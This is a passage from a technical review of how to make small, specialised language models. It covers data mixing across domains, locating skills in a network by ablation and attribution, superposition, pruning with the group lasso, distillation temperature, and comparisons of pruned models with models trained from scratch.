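Data from neighbouring domains may help more than general text. Another paper titled *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), subtitled *Every Programming Language Matters*, compared two ways of training a model on 128 billion tokens. The model trained either on 64 billion tokens of one programming language twice, or on those tokens once and 64 billion tokens of another language once. For most of the languages with little data of their own, adding a second language helped significantly more than repeating the first. This agrees with the toy experiments on parities, in which related tasks helped much more than unrelated ones. If a domain is too small, the easiest remedy is probably to add data from related domains before resorting to the whole web.

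### General training first, then a split

In *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) asked how much general training a set of specialised models should share. They sorted a large web corpus by meaning into 16 clusters. They first trained a single model on all the clusters, then made 16 copies and continued training each copy on its own cluster. The total amount of training was fixed, so a longer shared phase left less training for specialisation.

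At 1.3 billion parameters, with budgets of 120, 240 and 360 billion tokens, specialists that skipped the shared phase did much worse than both a single general model and specialists that had gone through that phase. At 125 million parameters, however, specialists did better with no general training.

A shortage of data explains much of this result, which looks like evidence that larger models need general training. Dividing 360 billion tokens among 16 specialists leaves each with 22.5 billion, or about 17 per parameter at the larger size. If the total is 120 billion, each gets about 6 per parameter. A shared phase is run once and benefits all 16, so if it takes up 160 of the 360 billion tokens, each specialist receives 172.5 billion tokens of training. A single narrow model has no other specialists to share this phase with, and Seto and colleagues remark that in this case one should train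 on the target domain for as long as there are data.

Specialists did better in their larger runs. With a budget of 720 billion tokens, the first 340 billion of them shared, the specialists had on average 9.33 per cent lower perplexity than a general model of the same size on legal, mathematical, scientific, biomedical and programming texts. Perplexity is computed from the loss and measures how poorly a model predicts the next token. Each specialist had trained on about half as many tokens as the general model.

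They also fitted a formula for the loss on one domain, which puts an exchange rate on general data:

L = E₀ + E_Δ + A / (D_k^α₁ + c·D^α₂) + B / N^κ

N is the number of parameters, D the number of general tokens and D_k the number of tokens from the domain. The constants, including c and the exponents, come from the fit. General tokens also count towards the domain, but c and α₂ give them a separate rate. E_Δ is a penalty for not specialising. It shrinks as the model grows or trains on more domain data, because a small general model lacks the capacity to learn everything. On runs left out of the fit, the formula's average error was between 0.012 and 0.023.

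The formula has no term for prerequisites. Its predicted loss falls steadily as domain data increase, even without any general data, whereas the parity networks made no progress on composite examples alone. Seto and colleagues built this steady fall into the formula as a requirement, so the formula's good fit is only weak evidence for it. Still, a sixteenth of the web is a broad domain, with easy pages as well as hard ones, and it probably contains most of its own prerequisites.

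In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a second Apple team ranked web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and trained models on the top of the ranking. With 10^20 arithmetic operations of training compute, keeping only the closest 3 per cent of the text worked best. With 10^23, the best share was 30 per cent. Broader data was therefore better when more compute was available, whereas in the experiments by Luo and colleagues larger models did better with code alone. The two results are compatible, because even the top 30 per cent of the ranking consists of the documents most like the target, and Luo and colleagues had nearly 900 billion tokens of code to draw on. Large models seem to benefit from more variety, which a rich domain can itself provide.

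Small trials would have misled a developer on both code and web text. Results from small models favoured adding general text to code, but larger models did better without it. On the web corpus, small-model results favoured skipping the shared phase, which larger models needed. A trial should therefore compare narrow and mixed data at two or more model sizes, with equal compute and about as many tokens per parameter as the final model will have. If the advantage of mixed data shrinks as the models grow, the domain can probably be learned on its own.

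### Many circuits or one algorithm

Even with plenty of good data, a narrow model may not match the best general one. Whether it can depends on whether the general model's strength comes from many separate mechanisms or from a single algorithm. Researchers who study the insides of networks often describe them as collections of circuits, small groups of connected features that each do one job, such as matching a closing bracket to the opening one. Michaud and colleagues start from this view and hope that what a network does on any particular task is much simpler than what it does overall. If the general model relies on a single algorithm instead, a coding model that leaves out law and cookery saves only the space needed to store facts about them.

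Some of the best evidence for many circuits comes from the Apple team's benchmark experiments, in which models of the same size, trained with the same compute, gained very different abilities from different data. The team trained models of 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens each, and chose the web text for each model to resemble a single benchmark. Every model came first, or tied for first, on the benchmark it was aimed at. The one aimed at TriviaQA, a quiz, answered 48.8 per cent of its questions, compared with 40.4 per cent for a model aimed at all ten benchmarks together. The one aimed at HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings for everyday scenes, scored 15.6 per cent on TriviaQA and 28.7 per cent on MMLU, the latter hardly better than guessing.

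A supporter of the single algorithm could reply that quizzes test facts, which everyone agrees have to be learned one by one. The results for Qwen2.5-Coder are harder to explain that way. Of the three versions, the one trained only on code was the best at coding but solved only 23.8 per cent of the school mathematics problems, while the version also trained on text and mathematics solved 64.5 per cent. These problems require several steps of reasoning and very little knowledge. However, they also require ordinary English, which the pure-code version had practised less.

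Some evidence also supports the single algorithm. When the Apple team chose web text to resemble 39 other benchmarks, their model averaged 60.9 per cent on the original ten, which had played no part in the choice. The average was 56.0 per cent without selection and 52.3 per cent with text chosen to resemble GitHub, the code-sharing site. Beyond the first five target benchmarks, each further batch improved the average on tests that had not been used to choose the text. Independent circuits would not obviously produce this result, although a wide enough collection of them might happen to cover the new tests.

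In a smaller example, Seto and colleagues trained a network of 12.9 million parameters to recall phone books of 80,000 random names with random 22-digit numbers. Even when two books had no entry in common, a network with a limited training budget recalled most if it trained on both books for the first 20 to 40 per cent of its training and then split into two specialists. Entries in one book couldn't help the network predict entries in the other, so the benefit presumably came from a shared procedure for storing and finding numbers. With much more joint training, accuracy collapsed, because the two books together held more than one network could memorise.

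This suggests looking for shared machinery and memorised material separately in the weights of a real model. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried this with OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, using the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss bends upwards as the weights move in some direction. For a single memorised passage, the loss curves very sharply in certain directions. These directions differ between passages, so they look flat when curvature is averaged over many texts. Directions that many kinds of text rely on stay curved in the average. Sorting directions from most to least curved should therefore put shared machinery first and memorised material last, without requiring a list of what the model has memorised.

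Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through the model and recorded the inputs to each weight matrix in the feed-forward blocks, along with the gradients of the loss at its output. From the inputs they computed typical input patterns v_j with strengths μ_j, and from the gradients, output patterns u_i with strengths λ_i. Each pair of an output pattern and an input pattern is one direction in the matrix, and the curvature of the loss along it is approximately λ_i·μ_j. They kept the pairs with the highest products, enough to make up a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero.

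The sorting seems to work. In one of the later layers, memorised passages activated the flattest half of the directions 23.1 per cent more strongly than other text did, while other text activated the most curved tenth 26 per cent more strongly. The researchers found the same pattern in an image classifier trained with random labels on a tenth of its pictures, which it could only get right by memorising. After they removed the flat directions from the language model, it recited far less of its training data, but it also became worse at recalling facts and at arithmetic. Its logical reasoning was preserved, and in some cases improved, as was its ability to answer questions when the text it was given contained the necessary fact.

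The evidence fits neither view completely. The directions that the edit keeps serve many tasks, as a shared algorithm would. But the edit damaged arithmetic, which most people would call reasoning, along with factual recall, and Merullo and colleagues conclude that arithmetic depends on specialised directions that few other tasks use. The division they found is between widely used and narrowly used parts of the weights, which only roughly matches the one between "reasoning" and "knowledge". A narrow coding model would then need the widely used parts and whatever narrowly used parts code relies on. Their edit doesn't make the model smaller, because each direction involves all the neurons in its layer, so the matrices keep their original size.

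The separation may also be less clean than it looks. A theoretical analysis in *Memorization Sinks* (2025) distinguishes between memorising a sentence through features specific to it, which are easy to remove later, and memorising it by shifting features that also serve other text. Under the analysis's assumptions, natural sentences end up stored in shared features, so removing them risks damaging general ability. Random phone numbers are probably easier to remove than encyclopaedia facts, because encyclopaedia articles have so much in common with the other text a model is trained on.

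One test would be to find the smallest model that matches a large general model at Python, and then the smallest that matches it at a much narrower task, such as writing database queries. As the task narrows, the required size should keep falling if the general model is a collection of circuits, but should soon level off if it runs on one algorithm. Another test would be to identify which directions in the weights a general model needs for each of two unrelated domains, such as chess problems and contract law. A small overlap would favour circuits and a large one the shared algorithm, provided that removing the directions needed by only one domain does not harm performance on the other. Both tests should use problems unlike anything in the training data, because a model that had memorised solutions could match the general model on familiar problems and still fail on new ones.

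## Finding where a skill sits in a network

An engineer who wants to keep a general model's coding ability and discard the rest first has to find the components that matter for coding. The usual procedure starts with data that require the skill, such as Python files. The engineer scores every component by how much it matters on those data, ranks them, removes some and measures the loss again. They remove the lowest-ranked components first to keep the skill, or the highest-ranked first to destroy it. They should also measure the loss on other data to check for damage to other skills.

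### Two ways to score a component

The direct way to score a component is to delete it and see what happens. Michaud and colleagues define the ablation score of a component g as the size of the resulting change in average loss:

s_g = | E[ L(θ) − L(θ without g) ] |

Here θ is the network's parameters, L is the loss on one example and E is the average over the chosen data. Because the average is taken before the absolute value, a component that helps on half the examples and does equal harm on the other half scores zero. A component whose removal would greatly lower the loss gets a high score, so this procedure keeps it.

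Every ablation score requires a separate run over the data. Llama-3.2-1B has about 131,000 neurons in its feed-forward blocks, so scoring all of them this way would take about 131,000 runs. The attribution score is a cheaper estimate that needs only one calculation of the gradient for all the components together:

ŝ_g = | Σ (∂L/∂θ_i) · (−θ_i) |, summed over the parameters θ_i that belong to g

Each term multiplies a parameter's gradient, ∂L/∂θ_i, by −θ_i, the change needed to bring that parameter to zero. The resulting linear estimate of the change in loss is accurate only if the loss keeps changing at the same rate until the parameter reaches zero.

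Attribution scores can fail to predict the effect of removing weights even in a network with only two, a and b. Suppose the loss is L = (a + b − 1)² and training has reached a = b = 0.5, where the loss is 0. The gradient for each weight is 2(a + b − 1), which is also 0, so both attribution scores are 0. An engineer who relied on these scores would delete both weights as useless, but removing either one raises the loss to 0.25, and removing both raises it to 1.

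This is a realistic worry, because training moves the parameters towards points where the gradient is close to zero. In a general model, the gradient on Python alone is usually not exactly zero, since training balanced Python against everything else, so attribution can still pick up some effect. Accounting for curvature would help more. In the example, half the second derivative times the square of the weight gives ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 0.25, the true increase in loss from removing one weight. Pruning methods based on second derivatives date back to 1989, but the full table of second derivatives is far too large to compute for a language model, as Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026) note in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*.

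Even exact ablation scores can mislead when an engineer removes many components together. The two weights each score 0.25, but removing both gives a score of 1, twice the sum. If two neurons do the same job and either is enough, each scores zero until the other is removed. Separate scores can also overstate the harm of removing components together. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes two components that push the output in opposite directions, so that removing either one does harm and removing both does none.

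Salim and colleagues measured how quickly a ranking of components goes out of date during pruning. They scored the attention heads and feed-forward neurons of Llama models, pruned the models, and scored the surviving components again. The old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.95 to 0.98 after 10 per cent had been removed, but 0.69 to 0.77 after 50 per cent. Components near the top and bottom mostly kept their places, while those in the middle moved most. An engineer who prunes heavily should therefore probably work in several rounds and rescore the components after each.

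### Why skills spread

Ordinary training does not favor keeping a skill in dedicated neurons. The loss depends on the network's output, so two solutions with the same output have the same loss, even if one uses 500 neurons and the other uses five.

There is an even stronger reason to expect mixing in the dimensions of the residual stream. If you rotate the stream's axes and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the network computes essentially the same outputs, but each new dimension is a blend of the old ones. So there is no special reason to expect a single dimension to be a meaningful unit. There is more reason to expect this of a neuron, because its activation function acts on one number at a time, and a rotation that mixed neurons would change the result.

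Many neurons are nevertheless polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. A single neuron might be active on Korean text, chemical formulas and closing brackets. Deleting it to remove chemistry would also affect the other two.

One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons or dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether the current word is inside a quotation. In two dimensions, only two directions can be at right angles to each other, but a network can represent three features there by placing their directions 120 degrees apart.

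| Feature | Both coordinates | Second coordinate deleted | First coordinate deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can check for A by measuring how far the activity points in A's direction. The result is 1 if only A is present and −0.5 if only B or only C is present, so a neuron that ignores negative values detects A correctly. This works well if the features rarely occur together. If A and B are both present, each reads only 0.5, and if all three are present, they cancel out.

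Deleting the second coordinate leaves A intact but makes B and C indistinguishable, since both are now −0.5. Deleting the first removes A and leaves B and C distinguishable, but this works only because A happens to lie along an axis. Neither deletion removes B alone. Removing chemistry from a real network without touching medicine is the same problem, but with thousands of dimensions and perhaps far more features.

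Researchers look for such features with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Michaud and colleagues cite studies that used this method and found most features spread across many dimensions. Many of these features have a clear meaning, so a feature can be a single direction even when it is spread over many neurons.

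### Entangled skills in parity networks

To test whether pruning could separate two skills, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on a version of CMSP with six control bits and 18 task bits, three for each subtask. The tasks formed two skill trees. One contained subtasks 0, 1 and 2 and the composite task {0,1,2}, and the other subtasks 3, 4 and 5 and the composite task {3,4,5}. The trees used different task bits, so the answer to a task in one tree didn't help with tasks in the other.

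The researchers deleted each neuron in turn to get its ablation score on 2,000 samples of the composite task {0,1,2}, then pruned the network starting with the lowest-scoring neurons. Accuracy on {0,1,2} tended to fall quickly. To test whether the skill was gone, they trained the pruned networks on {0,1,2} for another 1,000 steps. That is too few steps for a network to learn the composite task without the simpler ones, so any network that regained its accuracy must have kept some of the mechanism for the task.

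Michaud and colleagues then looked at networks pruned as heavily as possible while still able to recover 98 per cent accuracy on {0,1,2}. A little further training often also restored part of their ability on {3,4,5}. Neurons that serve only {3,4,5} should score close to zero on {0,1,2} and be among the first pruned, so the surviving neurons probably served both trees. In support of this, some neurons had high scores on most of the individual subtasks in both trees.

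The amount of entanglement varied greatly with the networks' width and random starting point, and in some networks the same pruning permanently removed {3,4,5}. All the networks had learned the same tasks, so learning these tasks doesn't require entangling them. Methods that change how a network arranges its skills may therefore reduce entanglement, and Michaud and colleagues separated the trees with one of them, the group lasso. The variation also means that successfully removing a skill from one network is weak evidence that the same procedure will work on another.

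### Random pruning of a language model

In Llama-3.2-1B, using attribution scores to choose which components to prune made little difference after further training. Michaud and colleagues computed the scores from 1,024 Python documents, then made two versions of the model, each with half the feed-forward neurons and a fifth of the residual-stream dimensions removed. They removed the lowest-scoring components from one version and randomly chosen components from the other, then trained both further on Python. The version pruned by attribution had a lower loss at first. After 5,365 steps, it matched the original model's loss of about 1.30, and the randomly pruned version had reached 1.301.

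Michaud and colleagues conclude that the features needed for Python do not seem to sit in a separate set of "Python" neurons, or at least not in one that attribution pruning can identify. That qualification matters because inaccurate attribution scores would also produce a tie. On a single batch of Python documents, the logarithms of the attribution scores and the true ablation scores had a correlation of 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for residual-stream dimensions.

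Choosing residual dimensions by attribution was therefore hardly different from choosing them at random, so this part of the experiment provides almost no evidence about where Python sits. Deleting a residual dimension alters every layer at once, and a linear estimate is unlikely to hold over such a large change. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists gradient attributions as a weakness of an earlier method because they often approximate a component's true importance poorly. The neuron scores were much better, so the result for neurons is harder to dismiss.

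Retraining could also have hidden a real difference. In *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025) removed individual weights from models with up to 72 billion parameters. They then adjusted the remaining weights, one part of the network at a time, to bring each part's output close to its original output. In a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters that had lost half its weights, this repair reduced perplexity from 16.0 to 8.9. After repair, the rule used to choose which weights to remove mattered less, especially in large models. Deleting the smallest weights, which can ruin a language model without repair, became competitive with much more sophisticated rules.

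Wagner and colleagues compared sensible pruning rules with one another rather than with random choice, and they mostly removed single weights instead of whole neurons. Still, their results show that two pruned models can perform equally well after retraining even if one lost more important parts than the other. A fairer test of where a skill sits would compare the models before retraining, or after a very short, fixed amount of retraining, as in the parity experiment.

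But retraining doesn't always erase the effect of the choice. Salim and colleagues pruned Llama models using scores from school mathematics problems, from novels, or from both, and combined pruning with a distillation stage. The mathematics problems gave the strongest signal for pruning, which suggests the scores captured something specific to the domain. The team tested only one domain and did each training run once.

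The randomly pruned model must also have kept much of what it had learned. Michaud and colleagues found that small models trained on Python from scratch needed far more data than pruned ones to reach the same loss. Keeping a random half of the neurons therefore greatly reduced the data needed, which is hard to explain if a few neurons alone hold the skill. But Python is a broad domain, and much of the loss may depend on mechanisms that the model uses for all text, so a narrower skill could be more local.

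*The Surprising Effectiveness of Randomness in LLM Pruning* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also reports that random pruning is an effective baseline for removing whole structures from language models, particularly at lower pruning ratios. At those ratios, a model may have spare neurons, so it would matter little which ones are removed.

### Neurons that matter for one task

The best evidence for task-specific neurons comes from removing the neurons that seem most important. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) studied four Qwen2.5 models specialised in mathematics or code, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. They recorded each feed-forward neuron's activity on 800 prompts from the model's own field and on prompts from two unrelated tasks, reading comprehension and everyday conversation. A neuron's selectivity is the difference between its average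 activity on the target task and on the unrelated tasks, divided by the standard deviation of its activity.

Removing the least selective neurons did less damage than removing random ones, for every model and at every pruning level. The larger mathematics model still solved 92.2 per cent of school mathematics problems after losing its least selective 10 per cent, compared with 94.5 per cent before. When Siam and colleagues removed the most selective neurons instead, the models nearly failed at their own task after losing 5 per cent and failed completely at around 10 per cent, while their answers on the unrelated tasks stayed fairly similar to the originals.

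So these models need some neurons much more for mathematics or code than for conversation, but their mathematical and coding abilities evidently also depend substantially on less selective neurons. When Siam and colleagues removed the least selective 35 per cent of neurons, the larger mathematics model's score fell to 57.9 per cent, and the larger coding model's fell from 85.4 to 43.3 per cent.

Siam and colleagues point out that their measure reflects the difference in a neuron's activity between tasks, not how useful the neuron is. A neuron with an activity of 0.5 on mathematics and 0.8 on conversation may get the same score as one with 0.1 and 0.4, although it is five times as active on mathematics. When choosing unrelated tasks, they left out code for the mathematics models and mathematics for the coding models, because earlier work suggests that the two share underlying structure. Their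 results therefore separate technical work from conversation, but don't show whether an engineer could remove mathematics and keep code.

A pruned model can also score poorly on a test without having lost the skill being tested. After losing the least selective 30 per cent of its neurons, the larger mathematics model failed to end 99.7 per cent of its answers properly, but 68.7 per cent of its answers were still correct. It often solved the problem and then repeated itself until it ran out of space. Salim and colleagues found that following instructions was the first ability to suffer from pruning. At 30 per cent pruning, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score on one instruction-following test fell from 0.74 to 0.41, while the model kept more than half its original accuracy on tests of knowledge and reasoning even at 50 per cent. They think that much of the loss on specialised tasks comes from a failure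 to respond coherently.

This makes the collapse at 10 per cent harder to interpret. The mathematics test counted only answers in a particular format, so a model that had lost only the format would have scored zero. For the unrelated tasks, the researchers used a more forgiving test, which measured how similar the answers were in meaning to the original model's. Some of the neurons that look essential for mathematics might therefore be essential for presenting an answer. But the collapsed models also produced a lot of nonsense, so lost formatting is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

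Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models*, looked for neurons that a specialised model can do without. They scored each neuron by how much its layer's output changed when they deleted it. To make a model for summarising Korean legal texts, for example, they listed the neurons with little effect on Korean text of all kinds, then did the same for legal text in all languages and for summaries of all kinds, and deleted only the neurons on all three lists. After losing a quarter of Llama3-8B's parameters, and without retraining, their models kept 92 per cent of the original's performance on Korean legal summaries, 83 per cent on English medical questions and 94 per cent on judging opinions in Chinese shopping reviews.

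Their larger set of experiments also included general tests of science, school mathematics and broad knowledge. The table gives Llama3-8B's average scores before and after pruning.

| Tests | Original | Pruned | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised by language | 46.7 | 38.9 | 83% |
| Specialised by domain | 59.8 | 53.2 | 89% |
| Specialised by task | 57.0 | 52.2 | 92% |
| General | 64.1 | 51.4 | 80% |

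The high general score means that the specialised models kept almost as much of their general ability as of their specialism. Zhao and colleagues count this as an advantage, and for many users it is one. It also means that many of the deleted neurons probably mattered little for any task. Finding such neurons is useful for making a model smaller, but it doesn't show which neurons the model needs for Korean or law.

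An engineer who only wants to damage a skill may need to know only part of its location. Siam and colleagues cite Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), who degraded targeted skills by setting the parameters of selected neurons to zero. But losing a few important neurons can disable a skill even when most of what it depends on remains, so a skill that can be degraded this way may still be spread widely across the network.

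### Other units

A skill spread over many neurons may still be compact when described in other units. In the example with three features, B involves both coordinates but is a single direction. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, looked for skills among such directions. They recorded a model's activity on thousands of mathematical solutions and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which that activity varied most. In Llama3-8B, the main direction separated symbolic calculus from conceptual reasoning about discrete objects such as graphs. The same solutions gave different directions in Qwen2.5-3B, so researchers cannot simply copy a list of skill directions from one model to another.

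Choosing training data along the most promising direction improved accuracy on a mathematics test by up to 20 per cent, and pushing the model's activity along a direction while it generated text also helped somewhat. These experiments strengthened skills but didn't test removing them. Principal component analysis always returns directions at right angles, so it can't recover all the features if they are in superposition. For example, two perpendicular axes can't line up with three features at 120 degrees to each other.

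Training can also make skills more local in the units a network already has. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compared ordinary language models with models trained so that most of their weights were zero. For a set of simple tasks, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. Deleting a circuit's few parts severely damaged performance on its task, so the rest of the network could not easily do the task without them. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), researchers could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models one at a time, which they could not do in ordinary models.

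Like the parity experiment, these results suggest that nonlocality depends on how a network was trained. They are less helpful to someone who already has an ordinary model, although the 2025 work also trained sparse models together with linear maps that translate between the sparse models' activity and that of an existing dense model. The tasks were much simpler than writing a program.

Parameter decomposition starts from an existing model and looks for better units in its weights. The reasoning, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains it, is that training may write mechanisms directly into the weights, which makes the weights a natural place to search. The method introduced in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) needed a great deal of memory, because every part it found was as large as the whole network. Later versions split each weight matrix W into much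 simpler pieces:

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

Each piece measures its input along one direction, V_c, and writes the result along another, U_c. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so they can represent mechanisms in superposition. A second network learns to predict each piece's importance for each token, from 0 to 1. Removing all or part of a piece with an importance of 0 should not change the model's output. Training penalises high importance, which pushes the method to explain each output with as few pieces as possible.

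Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) check this requirement more strictly. They search for the combination of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal does the most harm, then train the pieces to withstand that removal. This should expose pairs of pieces that cancel each other out and look unimportant only when both are missing.

The researchers applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. It found 9,972 active pieces, and the model needed an average of 205 of them, about 2 per cent, for any one token. Many pieces had a recognisable role. In the attention layers, single pieces typically spanned several heads, so a mechanism spread across heads could be described with only a few pieces. As a demonstration, the researchers used their understanding of some of the pieces to edit the weights by hand, and changed how the model predicted emotions.

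The decomposition does not yet reproduce the model faithfully. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces with an importance above 0, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. A short search for harmful combinations of pieces did fairly little damage, but a search eight times as long made the model's output completely different from the original's.

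The 2 per cent figure also applies to a single token, and a skill such as Python involves many. A closing bracket, a variable name and an English comment may each need a different 205 pieces. If all Python files together needed most of the 9,972 pieces, Python would be as nonlocal in these units as in neurons. To find out whether a skill is local, researchers would have to collect the pieces it needs across its whole domain, remove the others and measure the effect on other skills.

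Isolating a skill that is local in these units would not automatically give a smaller network. Deleting pieces leaves the matrices at their original size, as with the directions that Merullo and colleagues removed. An engineer could store the remaining pieces separately, but this saves memory only if there are few enough of them. In Bushnaq and colleagues' model, a feed-forward matrix has 768 × 3,072 entries, about 2.36 million, and each piece takes 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers to store. Separate storage therefore saves memory only if fewer than 615 pieces remain per matrix.

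## Cutting down a dense model: pruning, distillation and training from scratch compared

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so the main way to reduce the compute needed to run it is to use fewer parameters. An engineer who has a general dense model and domain data can prune the model, train a small new network to copy its outputs, or train a small network on the data alone. Michaud and colleagues compared these routes on handwritten digits and on Python, and pruning needed the least data on both. But they did not count the resources used to train the general model, and later experiments show that pruning's advantage shrinks with longer training.

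### Pruning and the group lasso

An engineer who prunes a model and then retrains it has to choose what to remove, how much to remove at a time and how long to retrain. Removing single weights usually does the least damage for a given number of parameters, but the weight matrices keep their shape, so the model runs hardly any faster on ordinary chips. Removing whole neurons, residual-stream dimensions or layers does more damage but makes the network actually smaller. Retraining with a badly chosen learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, can destroy what survived pruning. In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried five learning rates for each experiment and kept the one with the lowest loss in a short trial run.

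With the group lasso, the engineer prepares the network before cutting it. Training continues on the wanted skill, and the quantity to minimise becomes

E[ L(θ) ] + λ · Σ_g √( Σ θ_i² ), where the inner sum runs over the weights in group g.

A group might be all the weights into and out of one neuron, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a neuron has two weights, 3 and 4, its penalty is √(9 + 16) = 5. If training shrinks them to 0.3 and 0.4, the penalty is 0.5. Because the penalty falls in proportion to the weights, the pressure to shrink is as strong on a nearly empty neuron as on a large one. A neuron keeps its weights only if shrinking them would raise the loss at least as fast as it lowers the penalty. With a penalty on the squared weights, this pressure would weaken as the weights shrank, leaving many neurons with small but nonzero weights. Penalising each weight separately would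 scatter zeros through the network without emptying any neuron enough to delete it.

The training data cover only the wanted skill, so shrinking weights used only for other skills does not increase the loss on those data, and the penalty gradually pushes these weights toward zero.

### Distillation and temperature

A distilled student usually starts from random weights. For each position in the training text, the teacher gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and a formula turns the logits z into probabilities:

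p(a) = exp(z_a / τ) / Σ_b exp(z_b / τ)

The student does the same with its own logits, and training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, Σ_a p_teacher(a) · log( p_teacher(a) / p_student(a) ). The divergence is zero when the two sets are identical. τ is the temperature. Suppose the teacher's logits for three tokens are 4, 2 and 0.

| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token |
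|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 20 | 36.7% | 33.2% | 30.1% |

At a higher temperature τ, unlikely tokens count for more in the loss, so the student learns more about how the teacher ranks the wrong answers. More of the training also goes into copying differences that may not matter. A high temperature also shrinks the gradient, so developers often multiply the loss by τ² to compensate.

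The best temperature depends on the case. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) got their best language-model students at a temperature of 1, and found that adding the ordinary loss on the actual next token made no clear difference. *Nemotron-H* (2025) also used 1. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which describes a compressed Polish model, credits temperature scaling with keeping the teacher's probabilities well calibrated for Polish word forms. Michaud and colleagues used 20 for digits and 2 for Python, and the Python setting may have slightly disadvantaged distillation in their comparison.

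### Parities and digits

The group lasso worked best on the parity networks with two skill trees, where plain pruning had often left the unwanted tree partly recoverable. Michaud and colleagues trained these networks on the composite task {0,1,2} for 10,000 steps with λ = 0.001, then scored the neurons again and pruned. They could now remove more neurons without losing {0,1,2}, and in the runs they show, further training did not bring back {3,4,5} at any level of pruning. These networks had at most a few hundred neurons, and the two trees shared no task bits, so the skills were probably less dependent on each other than chemistry and medicine are.

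For a more natural task, they used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and tried to make a network that recognises only the even ones. The general model had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons and got 98.7 per cent of all digits right. They tried four ways to make a smaller network and compared how many neurons and training examples each needed to reach 97 per cent accuracy on even digits, averaging results over ten runs.

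Both kinds of pruning beat distillation and training from scratch, most clearly for larger networks. Aggressively pruned networks could also reliably pass the 97 per cent mark with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, about 1 per cent of the original number, while new networks could not, with or without a teacher. Since the pruned networks show that this size is enough for the task, the difficulty for new networks must lie in finding a solution during training. A large network may develop good detectors for loops and strokes more easily because it starts with more random candidates, and pruning then keeps the useful ones.

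In this experiment, the researchers applied the group lasso penalty during pruning and deleted each neuron when the size of its weights fell below 0.05. Once the network was small enough, they switched off the penalty and let the network recover. The results depended heavily on λ and the other settings. It often worked best to prune quickly, accept a large drop in accuracy and recover from it afterwards.

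### Python

Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B to six sizes, removing 50 to 95 per cent of its feed-forward neurons and 50 to 90 per cent of its residual-stream dimensions, then retrained each version on Python files. They also trained new networks of nine sizes on Python alone, and set out to train networks of the same nine sizes to match the probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B, a general model with 8 billion parameters. To reach a given loss at a given size, the pruned models needed far less data than either group of new networks. They call this finding tentative.

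The group lasso was less useful here than on parities. Training with the penalty made the model easier to prune but slightly raised its loss before any pruning. A model pruned without the penalty also recovered after a little more training on Python, so the penalty seemed unnecessary. The penalised runs took three days each on one GPU, followed by a day of recovery training. However, this comparison measured only Python loss, whereas the group lasso's main success on parities was removing the other skill.

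The result may depend more on the starting weights than on the training method. The pruned models began with much of what Llama-3.2-1B had learned about code and English, while the distilled students began untrained. Michaud and colleagues cite earlier work in which pretraining a student before distillation substantially improved it. They did not try distilling into a pruned model, which would combine the benefits of inherited weights and a teacher.

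Michaud and colleagues also counted only the data used after pruning began. This leaves out the original training of Llama-3.2-1B and of the larger model behind it, since they cite the Llama 3.2 release as an example of distillation after pruning. The omission matters to anyone deciding whether general models are needed to make narrow ones, though not to an engineer who can download the weights for free. Michaud and colleagues add that they did not adjust the training settings to each model's size, so all their language models could probably have done better.

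### What longer training does to the lead

Xu and colleagues took the original model's training into account when they compared pruning with training from scratch. They trained a model with Llama-3.1-8B's architecture on 200 billion tokens of web text, pruned it by half in eight different ways, and retrained each pruned model on another 50 billion tokens. For each pruned model, they also trained two networks of the same shape from random weights, one on the 50 billion tokens and the other on all 250 billion. The table gives average accuracy on eight tests of common sense, science and reading.

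| Pruning method | What it removed | New network, 50 billion tokens | Pruned network | New network, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron-depth | Whole layers | 60.7% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Minitron-width | Stream dimensions and neurons | 59.9% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| Sheared LLaMA | Stream dimensions and neurons | 58.4% | 65.9% | 65.3% |
| FLAP | Attention heads and neurons | 57.7% | 66.5% | 65.1% |
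| SparseGPT 2:4 | Two of every four weights | 62.1% | 66.7% | 67.1% |
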